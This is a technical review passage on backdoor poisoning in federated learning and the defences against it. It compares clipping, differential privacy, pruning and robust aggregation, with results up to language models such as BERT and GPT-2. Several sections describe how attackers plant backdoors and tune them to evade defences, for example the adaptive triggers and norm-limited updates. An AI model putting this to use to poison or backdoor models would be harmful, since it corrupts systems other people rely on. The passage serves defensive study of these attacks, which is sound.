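More noise does not always give a stronger guarantee about what the model answers. Imagine a server that trains many times with fresh noise and answers with the class that has the highest average confidence. Let that confidence be $p_A$ for the winning class and $p_B$ for the runner-up. Attackers can push the first no lower than $e^{-k\varepsilon}p_A$ and the second no higher than $e^{k\varepsilon}p_B$, so the answer is safe as long as

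$$k < \frac{\ln(p_A/p_B)}{2\varepsilon}$$

In an invented example, the confidences at $\varepsilon=1$ are 0.90 and 0.05, and the answer can withstand one attacker. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, more noise might change the confidences to 0.85 and 0.08, and the answer can withstand two. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the noise might damage the model so badly that the confidences become 0.40 and 0.30, and the answer can withstand none. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, moderately strong privacy likewise improved the guarantee and very strong privacy weakened it.

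### Client-level differential privacy

A guarantee for single records gives no useful protection against a malicious client that can poison hundreds of them, since 500 records at $\varepsilon=1$ give a multiplier of $e^{500}$. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) instead compares datasets that differ by all of one client's data. The number $k$ then counts clients instead of records, and $\varepsilon$ covers the whole of training, so an attacker who takes part in 20 rounds still counts as one client.

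The server picks each client with probability $q$, and the chosen clients train as usual. It then clips each client's whole update to a length $S$ and adds noise to the sum. In Xie and colleagues' notation, with $m$ clients per round,

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i}\text{Clip}(\Delta w_t^i, S) + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2S^2)\right)$$

A low limit distorts the honest clients' updates, while a high one requires more noise for the same $\varepsilon$.

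Noise gives the strongest privacy guarantee when there is a huge number of clients, because each one takes part in only a tiny share of the rounds. McMahan and colleagues calculated $\varepsilon$ for a million clients and a noise multiplier of 1. After 1,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ was 1.28 with 1,000 clients per round and 3.06 with 10,000. Many backdoor experiments have 100 clients and pick ten each round, so a client takes part in a tenth of the rounds and the same noise gives a far weaker guarantee.

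On a word-prediction task with 763,430 users, differentially private training matched the accuracy of ordinary training at $\varepsilon = 4.6$, but it needed about 60 times as much computation. This value of $\varepsilon$ may be acceptable for privacy, but it guarantees almost nothing about backdoors, because one malicious client could still multiply the probability of an outcome by $e^{4.6}$, or about 100.

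Client-level DP is also called central DP when the server adds the noise, and the clients must trust it to do so. Under local DP, each client runs DP-SGD on its own records before sending anything, so it doesn't need to trust the server, but a malicious client can skip DP-SGD. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) compared the two in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* and found that the backdoor became stronger when only the honest clients applied local DP.

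### Weak differential privacy

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, dropped the privacy guarantee and kept the mechanism. To replace the shared model in a round with 30 equally weighted clients, an attacker has to send an update about 30 times as long as the change it wants. A server can ignore any update longer than a limit $M$. Assuming that the attacker knows $M$ and stays just within it, ignoring long updates is equivalent to clipping them:

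$$\Delta w_{t+1} = \sum_{k}\frac{\Delta w^k_{t+1}}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta w^k_{t+1}\rVert_2/M)}$$

With $M=3$ and 30 clients, the attacker can move the model by at most 0.1 per round. Most honest updates had a norm below 2, so clipping at 3 hardly affected them.

Sun and colleagues then added a little Gaussian noise, choosing the amount by experiment instead of aiming for a particular $\varepsilon$, and called the result "weak" differential privacy. The noise lets the server use a looser clipping limit. Their text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but their figure gives it as the standard deviation. The two readings differ by a factor of about six in standard deviation, and anyone reproducing the defence has to guess which is right.

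Weak DP gives almost no useful privacy guarantee. Naseri and colleagues point out that it adds a fixed amount of noise each round without accounting for earlier rounds, so the privacy loss accumulates. By simple addition, 300 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each give a total $\varepsilon$ of 150.

The names in published comparisons can hide this. Qin and colleagues use "DP" for a defence that clips updates to length 1 and adds noise with $\sigma = 0.0015$. With ten equally weighted clients per round, one client can move the average by 0.1, about 67 times the noise on each weight. The noise multiplier is at most 0.015, and $\varepsilon$ would be above 2,000 for a single round, so this is weak DP. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses "WeakDP" for a defence that clips the weights of the combined model, whereas Sun and colleagues clip each client's update.

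Weak DP can still stop attacks, because clipping alone prevents an attacker from overwriting the model in one round. Weak DP is much less effective against attackers who appear in many rounds or in large numbers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor survived clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round. Stricter clipping and more noise stopped the backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

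### Fine-pruning

Clipping and noise work during training, whereas pruning starts from a finished model that may already contain a backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) built on an observation from *BadNets* that images containing the trigger activated some neurons whose output stayed near zero on clean images. The backdoor apparently used spare capacity in the network. The defender therefore runs clean validation data through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that detect visual patterns). The defender then removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy falls below a chosen threshold.

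Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The defender first removes neurons that respond to nothing, which changes neither accuracy nor ASR. Removing the backdoor neurons then makes the ASR fall sharply. After that, the defender starts to remove neurons that the ordinary task needs. In their tests, the ASR fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they cannot measure the ASR and have to rely on the accuracy threshold to decide when to stop. With a permitted accuracy loss of 4%, pruning cut the ASR from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% on a traffic sign detector.

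They then tested an attacker who controls the whole of training and expects pruning. This attacker can make the same neurons handle clean and triggered inputs, and leave dormant neurons as decoys. Against this attack, pruning lowered the ASR on the face recogniser only when clean accuracy was already below 23%.

Their defence was to prune the network and then fine-tune it, which means continuing training briefly on clean data. Pruning removes dormant backdoor neurons, which fine-tuning alone should leave untouched because clean data produces no gradient for them. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into active neurons, fine-tuning changes those. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then ASR.

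| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware attack | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Signs, ordinary attack | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Signs, pruning-aware attack | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

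The explanation fits the speech and sign results better than the face results, where fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor completely. The sign attack has no target class, so any misreading caused by the trigger counts as a success, which makes the remaining ASRs of 29% and 37% hard to compare with the other rows. Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and say they cannot rule out an attack that survives fine-pruning.

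### Adversarial neuron pruning

Low activity is a rule of thumb for finding backdoor neurons. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead look for them by perturbing the network. They multiply each neuron's weights by $1+u$ and its bias (a constant added to its input) by $1+v$, where $u$ and $v$ lie between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, and search for the values that raise the loss on clean images the most. For the same limit $\rho$, backdoored networks made more errors than a harmless one, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class although no image carried a trigger. This is probably because a slight perturbation can activate a dormant backdoor neuron.

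Poisoning also enlarges the target class, which could by itself bias the network towards that class. To test this, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data. Its error rate was almost the same as that of the ordinary clean network.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) uses this weakness to decide what to remove. Every neuron gets a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and the defender solves

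$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,\mathcal L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{u,v\in[-\rho,\rho]^n}\mathcal L\big((m+u)\odot w,\,(1+v)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss on clean data, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's number. The first term is the loss of the masked network, which rises if the masks remove something useful. The second is the loss after the worst perturbation. With $\rho = 0.4$, a neuron with a mask of 1 can reach 1.4 times its normal weight, but one with a mask of 0 can reach only 0.4 times, so lowering the mask of a sensitive neuron reduces the worst-case loss. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$, which balances the two terms, to 0.2.

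In practice the procedure alternates between the two problems:

1. Set all masks to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, start from a random perturbation and make one step towards the worst one.
3. Adjust the masks to reduce the combined loss, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in the main experiments.
5. Remove every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restore the others to full strength.

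Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's output and would cancel the perturbation. In those networks, Wu and Wang perturb and mask the rescaling parameters instead.

ANP leaves the remaining weights unchanged and has few values to learn. ResNet-18, the network in most of the experiments, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a small set of clean images can be enough. The table gives averages of Wu and Wang's CIFAR-10 results across the six attacks they tested. Without a defence, average clean accuracy was 94.0% and average ASR 97.6%.

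| Clean images | ANP: accuracy | ANP: ASR | Fine-pruning: accuracy | Fine-pruning: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 93.5% | 1.9% | 86.7% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 92.5% | 1.2% | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 2.1% | 90.4% | 34.2% |

With less clean data, fine-pruning mostly fails to remove the backdoor, while ANP still removes it but loses accuracy. Wu and Wang write that ANP kept the ASR below 5% even with 50 images. Their table has one exception, an average of 5.70% against the Blend attack, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points over five runs, so at least one run must have gone badly. Their *BadNets* results, including the standard deviation, are identical with 50 and 500 images, so one of the two may be a copying error.

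The search for the worst perturbation needs careful tuning. Against Blend with 500 clean images, one step at $\rho=0.4$ brought the ASR to 0.46%, but ten steps left it at 31.34% because so many neurons looked sensitive that the backdoor ones no longer stood out. At $\rho=0.1$, the ASR was 65.19% after one step and 0.90% after ten. A smaller network, MobileNet-V2, needed $\rho=0.2$ because the procedure didn't converge at 0.4. Someone defending a real model cannot measure ASR to choose these settings. Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor and tuning against that, and in their tests a value of $\alpha$ chosen this way also worked against the other attacks.

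### Who has clean data

Both pruning methods were designed for a customer who gets a finished model from someone else and has some trustworthy data to check it with, but there is no such customer when several parties train a model together.

A federated server has the whole model but usually no data. Dao and colleagues argue that giving the server clean data for a defence defeats the privacy purpose of federated learning, and the server in their benchmark has none. An honest client has both the model and its own data, but that data may cover little of the task. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, each client had 500 images, as many as ANP used, but they came from only two of the ten classes. Pruning with such data could easily remove neurons that the other eight classes need.

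*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) describes a way to prune a model without collecting clients' data. Each client ranks the filters (pattern detectors) in the last convolutional layer by their activity on its own data, and the server averages the rankings and prunes the filters ranked least active. Malicious clients can misreport their rankings, so the method needs enough honest clients to outweigh them.

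In vertical split learning, the server could set aside some labelled records for pruning its top model, but the embeddings for those records still come from the clients, including the malicious one. In U-shaped split learning, the server could rank the neurons of its backbone by activity without labels, but it could not measure accuracy to decide when to stop pruning. ANP needs the loss, so an honest client would have to cooperate at every step.

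### Krum and trimmed mean

Filters judge the contributions instead of the finished model. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates in a round are malicious. It scores each update by its squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i}\lVert \Delta w^i - \Delta w^j\rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. The server keeps the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum keeps several of the lowest-scoring updates and averages them, which wastes less of the honest clients' work.

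In trimmed mean (Yin and colleagues, 2018), the server sorts the clients' values for each weight separately, drops a share $\beta$ from each end and averages the rest, so a client's value can be dropped for one weight and kept for another.

In a toy model with a single weight, four honest clients send changes of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a malicious client sends 5.0.

- Plain averaging gives 1.8, although the honest average is 1.0.
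- Krum with $f=1$ compares each value with its two nearest neighbours and picks 1.1, whose score is 0.02. The malicious value scores 29.65.
- Trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest value and averages the other three, which also gives 1.1.

Both rules stop the attack, but they also ignore the honest client that sent 0.7. If that client was the only one with pictures of some class, the model would learn that class more slowly. Fang and Chen point out that these rules usually assume clients have similarly distributed data, which is rare in federated learning. They add that a rule strict enough to stop a backdoor can greatly slow ordinary training.

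An update's distance from the centre is also an imperfect sign that it is malicious. A real model has millions of weights, and a backdoor may need only small changes to some of them, so a malicious update can be closer to the centre than an honest update from an unusual client.

### FLAME

FLAME combines a filter with clipping and noise. In each round the server does the following:

1. It measures the angle between every pair of updates and groups them with a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN. The smallest group that the algorithm accepts must contain more than half of the updates, so there can be only one, and the server discards everything outside it.
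2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length of the round's updates. The limit therefore adapts as updates shrink during training, unlike Sun and colleagues' fixed $M$.
3. It averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that median length, with a factor $\lambda$.

FLAME uses clustering to filter out updates that point in an unusual direction and clipping to shorten very long ones. It then adds noise to counter any small malicious change that gets past both steps, so it needs less noise than a defence that relies on noise alone. Qin and colleagues used $\lambda=0.001$. With ten equally weighted clients, that corresponds to a noise multiplier of 0.01, so FLAME's noise gives no stronger a privacy guarantee than weak DP.

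Qin and colleagues set the minimum group size to $n-f$ with $f=2$, so a group must contain at least eight of the ten clients. A larger minimum excludes a malicious minority more reliably, but if the honest clients' data differs a lot, there may be no group of eight.

### The honest-majority assumption

Filters that treat the majority's behaviour as normal fail when the majority is malicious. If three of the five clients in the toy case are malicious and all send 5.0, the distances among their updates are zero, so Krum picks 5.0. If the two honest clients send 1.0 and 1.1, trimmed mean gives 3.7.

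Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f+2$, which is stricter than requiring an honest majority. With ten clients in a round, it allows at most three malicious ones. Trimmed mean requires the malicious share to be at most $\beta$, which must be below one half.

The condition applies to the clients in each round, which the server picks at random, so a federation with a safe majority overall can have rounds without one. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, the number of malicious clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, as Sun and colleagues note, because the server draws clients without replacement.

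| Malicious clients among the ten | Share of rounds | Expected rounds out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more (Krum's condition fails) | 11.0% | 22 |
| 5 or more (no honest majority) | 2.5% | 5 |
| 6 or more (malicious majority) | 0.4% | 0.8 |

Over 200 rounds, the chance of at least one round with a malicious majority is about 55%. One such round may be enough to implant the backdoor if the server does not also limit the length of updates, which is a good reason to combine filtering with clipping, as FLAME does. Picking more clients per round would also help, because the malicious share would vary less.

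DP does not require most clients to be honest, but its guarantee usually becomes vacuous long before attackers are in the majority. ANP and fine-pruning don't depend on the number of attackers, provided that whoever runs them has clean data.

### Where each defence acts

A defender can also act at inference, when the trained model classifies new inputs. Fang and Chen describe a method by Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) in which the server trains many models, each with a random subset of the clients, and combines their votes on each input. If one of 100 clients is malicious and each model uses ten, on average 90% of the models are trained without that client's updates. The drawback is that the server must train all those models, and Xie and colleagues give 500 models as an example. In vertical split learning, the server can also check the embeddings that arrive at inference.

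| Defence | Where it acts | Who runs it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD (local DP) | During training, on each record's gradient | Each client | Malicious clients following the procedure, and few poisoned records |
| Client-level DP | On updates | Federated server | Few malicious clients among very many |
| Norm clipping, weak DP | On updates | Federated server | A limit too low for the attacker and high enough for honest clients |
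| Krum, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean | On updates | Federated server that can see each update | An honest majority with similar data |
| FLAME | On updates | Federated server that can see each update | An honest majority whose updates point in similar directions |
| Fine-pruning | After training | Anyone with the whole model | Clean data, and labels for fine-tuning |
| ANP | After training | Anyone with the whole model | Clean, labelled data covering all classes |
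| Voting among models | During training and at inference | Federated server | Enough computing power, and few malicious clients |

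## Clipping, noise and pruning tested in federated learning

Clipping updates and adding a small amount of noise would be an easy defence for a federated server to use, because it requires neither clean data nor a guess about which clients are malicious. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether it is enough. Bagdasaryan and colleagues thought it was not, because the settings that stopped their backdoor also ruined the model's clean accuracy. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, since a backdoored model lies unusually far from the shared one. With a noise level of 0.1, the backdoor still worked a quarter of the time. A year later, Sun and colleagues tested the same two steps on a different task and were more optimistic.

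### The case for clipping

Sun and colleagues used EMNIST, a dataset of handwriting that records who wrote each character. Each of 3,383 writers became a client with about 100 images of digits, and the server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s only when they were written by 30 particular people, about 300 images in all. The handwriting itself was the trigger, with no pattern added to the images. Honest clients could hold some of the same 7s with the correct label.

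Malicious clients made up 3.3% of the total in some runs, an average of one attacker per round, and 0.33% in others, an average of one every ten rounds. Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on this share, and the attack weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. It also weakened when the attacker targeted the handwriting of more people, probably because a network of fixed size then has to learn more exceptions.

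Sun and colleagues tested clipping with one attacker in every round. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little noise made that limit much more effective. They published these results only as graphs. Naseri and colleagues report that ASR fell from 89% to 5% at the limit of 3.

The weakness is that Sun and colleagues offered no rule for choosing the clipping limit or the noise level, and a real server cannot measure the attack success rate to find out which settings work.

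### Backdoors built from rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) largely removed a condition that had helped the defence. When honest clients hold correctly labelled copies of the inputs that the attacker targets, their training keeps correcting the model. The paper therefore used "edge cases", inputs that hardly any other client would have. For CIFAR-10 these were photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", and for digits they were 7s from old Swedish church records labelled "1". The ordinary test sets contain neither, so clean accuracy cannot reveal the backdoor.

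The digit experiment closely resembled the earlier one, with 3,383 clients and 30 per round. The attack still implanted the backdoor, even though the clipping limit was 2, stricter than the 3 that had worked before, and an attacker appeared only once every ten rounds. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 200 clients with ten per round, the same attack frequency, and a starting model with 77.7% clean accuracy. A third experiment, on tweet sentiment, had 1,948 clients.

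Wang and colleagues tested these three tasks against clipping, weak DP, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, which replaces the average with a point that has a small total distance to all the updates. Attackers who controlled the weights they submitted, and kept their updates short enough, got past all five. Attackers who could only alter their own training data got past clipping and RFA. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped them on images, while on tweets only Krum did. The results are plotted over the training rounds, so there is no single ASR for each defence.

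These tests were demanding because the attackers who controlled their weights tuned the length of their updates to each defence, which assumes they knew which defence was in use. The evidence on planes is also limited, because the 196 test images are 49 photographs in four rotations. One photograph can therefore change the ASR by two percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then gave some of the rare images, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack weakened as the honest clients' share of these images grew, but it was still fairly strong when they held half. This explains much of the difference between the two papers' results, because clipping looks good when honest clients regularly train on the kind of images the attacker targets and much worse otherwise.

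There is also a theoretical argument that a clipping limit cannot be safe in general. Most image networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny alteration that produces a wrong answer. Suppose alterations of length at most $\epsilon$ are enough to fool a network on $n$ rare inputs. Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker can get the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs by changing the weights $W$ of a single layer, and that the change needs to be no larger than

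$$\lVert \Delta W\rVert \le \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how distinctly the layer represents all the examples, including the ordinary ones whose answers must stay the same. If $\epsilon$ is small and the rare inputs look distinctive, a small change to the weights is enough, and an attacker can spread it over several rounds. But the proof requires the layer's representations of all the examples to be linearly independent. A layer with 512 inputs can satisfy that for at most 512 examples, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. So the theorem makes small backdoors plausible, but a server can't use it to work out how small they are.

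Enough noise stopped the attack on planes, but overall accuracy fell, and accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell even faster. Krum had a similar side effect. When Wang and colleagues gave Southwest images to ten honest clients as well as the attacker, Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. In another run, one honest client out of 90 had 588 extra photographs of WOW Airlines planes. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the model did badly on those planes. A defence can therefore harm clients with unusual data without the harm showing up in the usual clean accuracy.

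### What each kind of differential privacy costs

Clipping and weak differential privacy (DP) give no useful privacy guarantee, so Naseri and colleagues tested whether DP with a useful guarantee could also stop backdoors. They followed the earlier EMNIST set-up, with 2,400 clients. Each round used 24 clients, one of them malicious. The attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the image "0". Training lasted 300 rounds, and the results are averages over five runs. Without an attacker, clean accuracy was about 94%.

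| Defence on EMNIST | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Clipping, limit 3 | 90% | 7% |
| Clipping, limit 5 | 90% | 37% |
| Weak DP, limit 5 | 90% | 16% |
| Local DP, $\varepsilon=7.5$ | 82% | 47% |
| Local DP, $\varepsilon=3$ | 62% | 10% |
| Client-level DP, $\varepsilon=8$ | 83% | 38% |
| Client-level DP, $\varepsilon=3$ | 78% | 6% |

(They also give the accuracy of local DP at $\varepsilon=3$ as 69% in one place.)

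Naseri and colleagues concluded that both kinds of DP defend better than clipping or weak DP but reduce accuracy somewhat. Their results support this only when clipping uses the looser limit of 5, as in their headline comparison. At a limit of 3, clipping has a lower ASR than local DP at $\varepsilon=3$ and 28 more points of accuracy. Client-level DP at $\varepsilon=3$ has an ASR one point lower than clipping, but its accuracy is 12 points lower. Someone who cares only about backdoors would choose clipping here. The reason to choose DP is that it also protects the clients' data.

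On CIFAR-10, DP looks better. The experiment used 100 clients, ten per round, one of them malicious, and the backdoor made the model classify red cars as cats. The undefended model had 84% clean accuracy and an ASR of 90%. Clipping at 10 cut the ASR to 26% without hurting accuracy, and weak DP cut it to 14%. Client-level DP at $\varepsilon=2.8$ reached an ASR of 8% with 78% accuracy, and local DP at $\varepsilon=2.5$ reached 10% with 67% accuracy. But Naseri and colleagues report only one clipping limit for this dataset, and a tighter one might have closed the gap, as it did on EMNIST.

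Every defence did worse on the text tasks. On next-word prediction with 51,548 Reddit users, client-level DP at $\varepsilon=1.2$ gave the lowest ASRs, but these were still 39% to 50%, depending on the trigger sentence. On sentiment classification of tweets from 660,120 accounts, client-level DP at $\varepsilon=2.2$ cut the ASR from 95% to 15%, but accuracy fell from about 80% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

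The low ASRs probably come mostly from the direct effects of clipping and noise, rather than from the privacy guarantee. The calculation of $\varepsilon$ for client-level DP assumes that the server picks clients at random, so that each one rarely takes part. In these runs an attacker took part in every round, so the stated $\varepsilon$ doesn't limit the attackers' combined influence.

The defences were less effective when there were more attackers. With 100 EMNIST clients all taking part in every round, ten of them malicious, client-level DP at $\varepsilon=3$ cut the ASR from 67% to 20% and accuracy from 98% to 82%. With 50 malicious clients, the ASR was still 47% with clipping at 5 and 42% with weak DP. On CIFAR-10, with half the clients malicious, it was 68% and 60% respectively.

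### Pruning by client votes

Pruning avoids having to decide how much noise a model can tolerate, but it needs clean data, which a federated server lacks. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, used information from the clients instead. In the ranking version, the server averages the clients' activity rankings for the neurons in the last convolutional layer. In the majority version, the server sets a pruning rate and each client votes to keep or remove each neuron, which limits how much one malicious client can distort the result. The server then prunes neurons, starting with the least useful, until accuracy on a small validation set drops. If it has no such set, it asks the clients to report accuracy, which malicious clients could also misreport.

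They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ten clients that each held only three of the ten digits. One client was malicious and scaled up its update to overwrite the shared model. They tested 18 backdoors, each making the model classify one digit as another, and measured ASR only on images of the digit under attack. Pruning brought the ASR below 10% in five of the 18 cases with the ranking vote and in seven with the majority vote. In every other case it stayed above 97%. The mean ASR for the ranking vote is about 72%, but no single case was close to that value.

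The failures probably came from neurons that the model uses for both the backdoor and ordinary digits. Removing them would damage the model, so the accuracy check stops pruning before it reaches them. Wu and colleagues therefore added a step that sets unusually large positive or negative weights in the same layer to zero. They reasoned that a backdoor relying on few neurons needs extreme weights to outweigh the many neurons that support the right answer.

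On a very small network, with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, this step alone cut the average ASR from over 99% to 3.2% and hardly changed accuracy. On a network with 20 and 50 neurons, it did not work without pruning first, perhaps because the backdoor could spread over spare neurons and needed no extreme weights. Wang and colleagues similarly found that their backdoor was easier to plant in wider networks than in narrower ones, though the narrower networks were also less accurate.

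In the last step, fine-tuning, all the clients train the pruned model for about ten more rounds. The clients include malicious ones, so the server zeroes extreme weights again afterwards. Each cell gives average clean accuracy and then attack success rate (ASR).

| | MNIST, 1 of 10 malicious | Fashion-MNIST, 1 of 10 malicious | CIFAR-10, 4 of 10 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.3% / 99.7% | 88.1% / 99.7% | 72.4% / 87.6% |
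| Pruning and zeroing | 94.4% / 8.4% | 82.5% / 1.9% | 71.0% / 13.0% |
| The same with fine-tuning | 96.9% / 4.7% | 86.4% / 6.4% | 71.5% / 32.7% |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing. Each CIFAR-10 attacker trained on a different piece of one trigger, a method called the distributed backdoor attack (DBA).

Fine-tuning recovers accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it adds only half a point and more than doubles the ASR. For one target class, the ASR rose from 4.1% to 49.1%. Four malicious clients out of ten can evidently rebuild much of a backdoor in a few rounds, so on this dataset a server would do better to stop after zeroing.

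The remaining ASRs are hard to interpret, partly because Wu and colleagues give no attack-free ASR for comparison. One of the CIFAR-10 backdoors makes the model label trucks as cars, which a model with 72% accuracy will sometimes do anyway, so some of the 18% ASR that remains for that pair is probably ordinary error. The remaining ASR also depends on the trigger. With the threshold for extreme weights fixed at three standard deviations, it was 0.4% for a one-pixel trigger on MNIST and 34.8% for a three-pixel trigger. Wu and colleagues say a tighter threshold would have helped, and they suggest tightening it until accuracy suffers.

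The paper also considers attackers who know about the defence and might send false rankings, hide the backdoor in neurons that ordinary images use, or avoid extreme weights. It reports that none of these tactics made much difference, and suggests that a 10% minority cannot sway the vote. It gives no figures for these tests, and researchers attacking their own defence have little reason to look hard for an attack that works.

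### An attack designed to survive the defences

Fang and Chen ran an independent test in 2023 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The clients held non-IID data from CIFAR-10 and from Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes. The malicious clients had full control of their own training. They altered only about 1% of the model's weights, choosing those that mattered least to the ordinary task, and adjusted the trigger to suit the model as it trained. This keeps their updates from standing out as scaled-up ones do.

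The new attack was compared with DBA and with Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in weights that honest clients seldom change. The first group of defences repairs the shared model. One prunes it by client votes, and the other two retrain it to imitate the clients' combined predictions. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks beat all three defences. On Tiny-ImageNet, the honest clients' updates gradually overwrote the DBA and Neurotoxin backdoors, but the new attack's backdoor survived.

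Pruning also caused sudden drops in accuracy in some rounds, because some of the large weights it set to zero mattered for ordinary images. Wu and colleagues had proposed pruning once, after training, but here the server zeroed outlying weights every few rounds while the attackers were still active. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that pruning cannot keep up with attackers who are still training, so the failure is not surprising. The test does not show how well a single repair after training would have worked against the new attack.

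Bulyan, which combines a Krum-style selection with a check on each weight, was the hardest defence to beat, and the attackers had to choose a different set of weights to get past it. Fang and Chen varied the number of malicious clients while the server always assumed at most four, the most that Bulyan's rule allows for 20 clients. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, after 100 rounds.

| Malicious clients out of 20 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
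|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.3% / 10.4% | 26.3% / 10.0% |
| 4 | 63.3% / 61.2% | 25.7% / 92.5% |
| 6 | 61.0% / 80.9% | 22.7% / 100% |
| 8 | 56.8% / 88.9% | 19.0% / 100% |

With four malicious clients, the server's assumption was correct, but the backdoor still succeeded. Bulyan is designed to keep training effective when some clients send bad updates, but a model can perform well on ordinary images while also learning a backdoor.

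In the remaining defence, CRFL, the server clips the weights of the combined model and adds noise to them in each round. To classify an input, CRFL takes a majority vote among many noisy copies of the model. With a noise level of 0.001, the new attack reached an ASR of nearly 100%. Adding enough noise to stop it in most rounds cut the model's accuracy by nearly half compared with plain averaging, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found five years earlier.

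Fang and Chen also measured how much each part of their attack contributed. Against CRFL on CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor training reached an ASR of 84.5% after 100 rounds. Altering the chosen weights raised it to 85.6%, and adjusting the trigger raised it to 98.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 65.5%, 67.5% and 99.9%. By round 100, then, the adjustable trigger accounted for nearly all the gain, so a defence that passes a test against a fixed trigger may fail against an attacker who can change it.

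They advised using Bulyan or CRFL when a model can lose some accuracy. This is reasonable for the attackers they considered, but a fifth of all clients is a large share. Sun and colleagues pointed out that a real phone network might have ten million clients, so a fifth would be two million compromised phones.

### Noise against screening in language models

Most of these experiments used small image networks. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?*, tested Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They trained BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences and GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) to predict the next word in Shakespeare. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, and 10% or 20% of the clients attacked between rounds 10 and 30. They compared clipping and weak DP with two defences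 that screen out suspicious updates, Multi-Krum and FLAME. FLAME also clips updates and adds noise.

These are the ASRs they describe, with 10% malicious clients for clipping and weak DP:

| Model and trigger | Clipping | Weak DP | Multi-Krum and FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fixed trigger (*BadNets* style) | 50% soon after the attack began | 100% | Below 10% |
| BERT, fixed trigger built to survive fine-tuning | Over 90% | 100% | Below 10% |
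| BERT, paraphrases by another language model | 61% on average | 61% on average | Below 50% |
| GPT-2, rare words | 94% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-2, whole sentences of abuse | 68% | Not stated | About 70% |

Screening clearly beat clipping and noise when the trigger was a fixed or rare piece of text. The paper supports few other conclusions, mainly because it reports no clean accuracy. Without it, we cannot rule out that screening damaged the models, as Krum did in the FedBAP experiments.

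The comparison may also be unfair to the noise-based defences. Kim and colleagues define weak DP as adding noise to the combined model, with no clipping in the formula, whereas Sun and colleagues always clipped first. That would explain why weak DP did worse than clipping alone on BERT. Kim and colleagues also leave the clipping limit out of their description of the settings, although the EMNIST results depended on it. One attacker among ten clients has three times the weight of one among 30, so the same limit would let it move the combined model three times as far per round.

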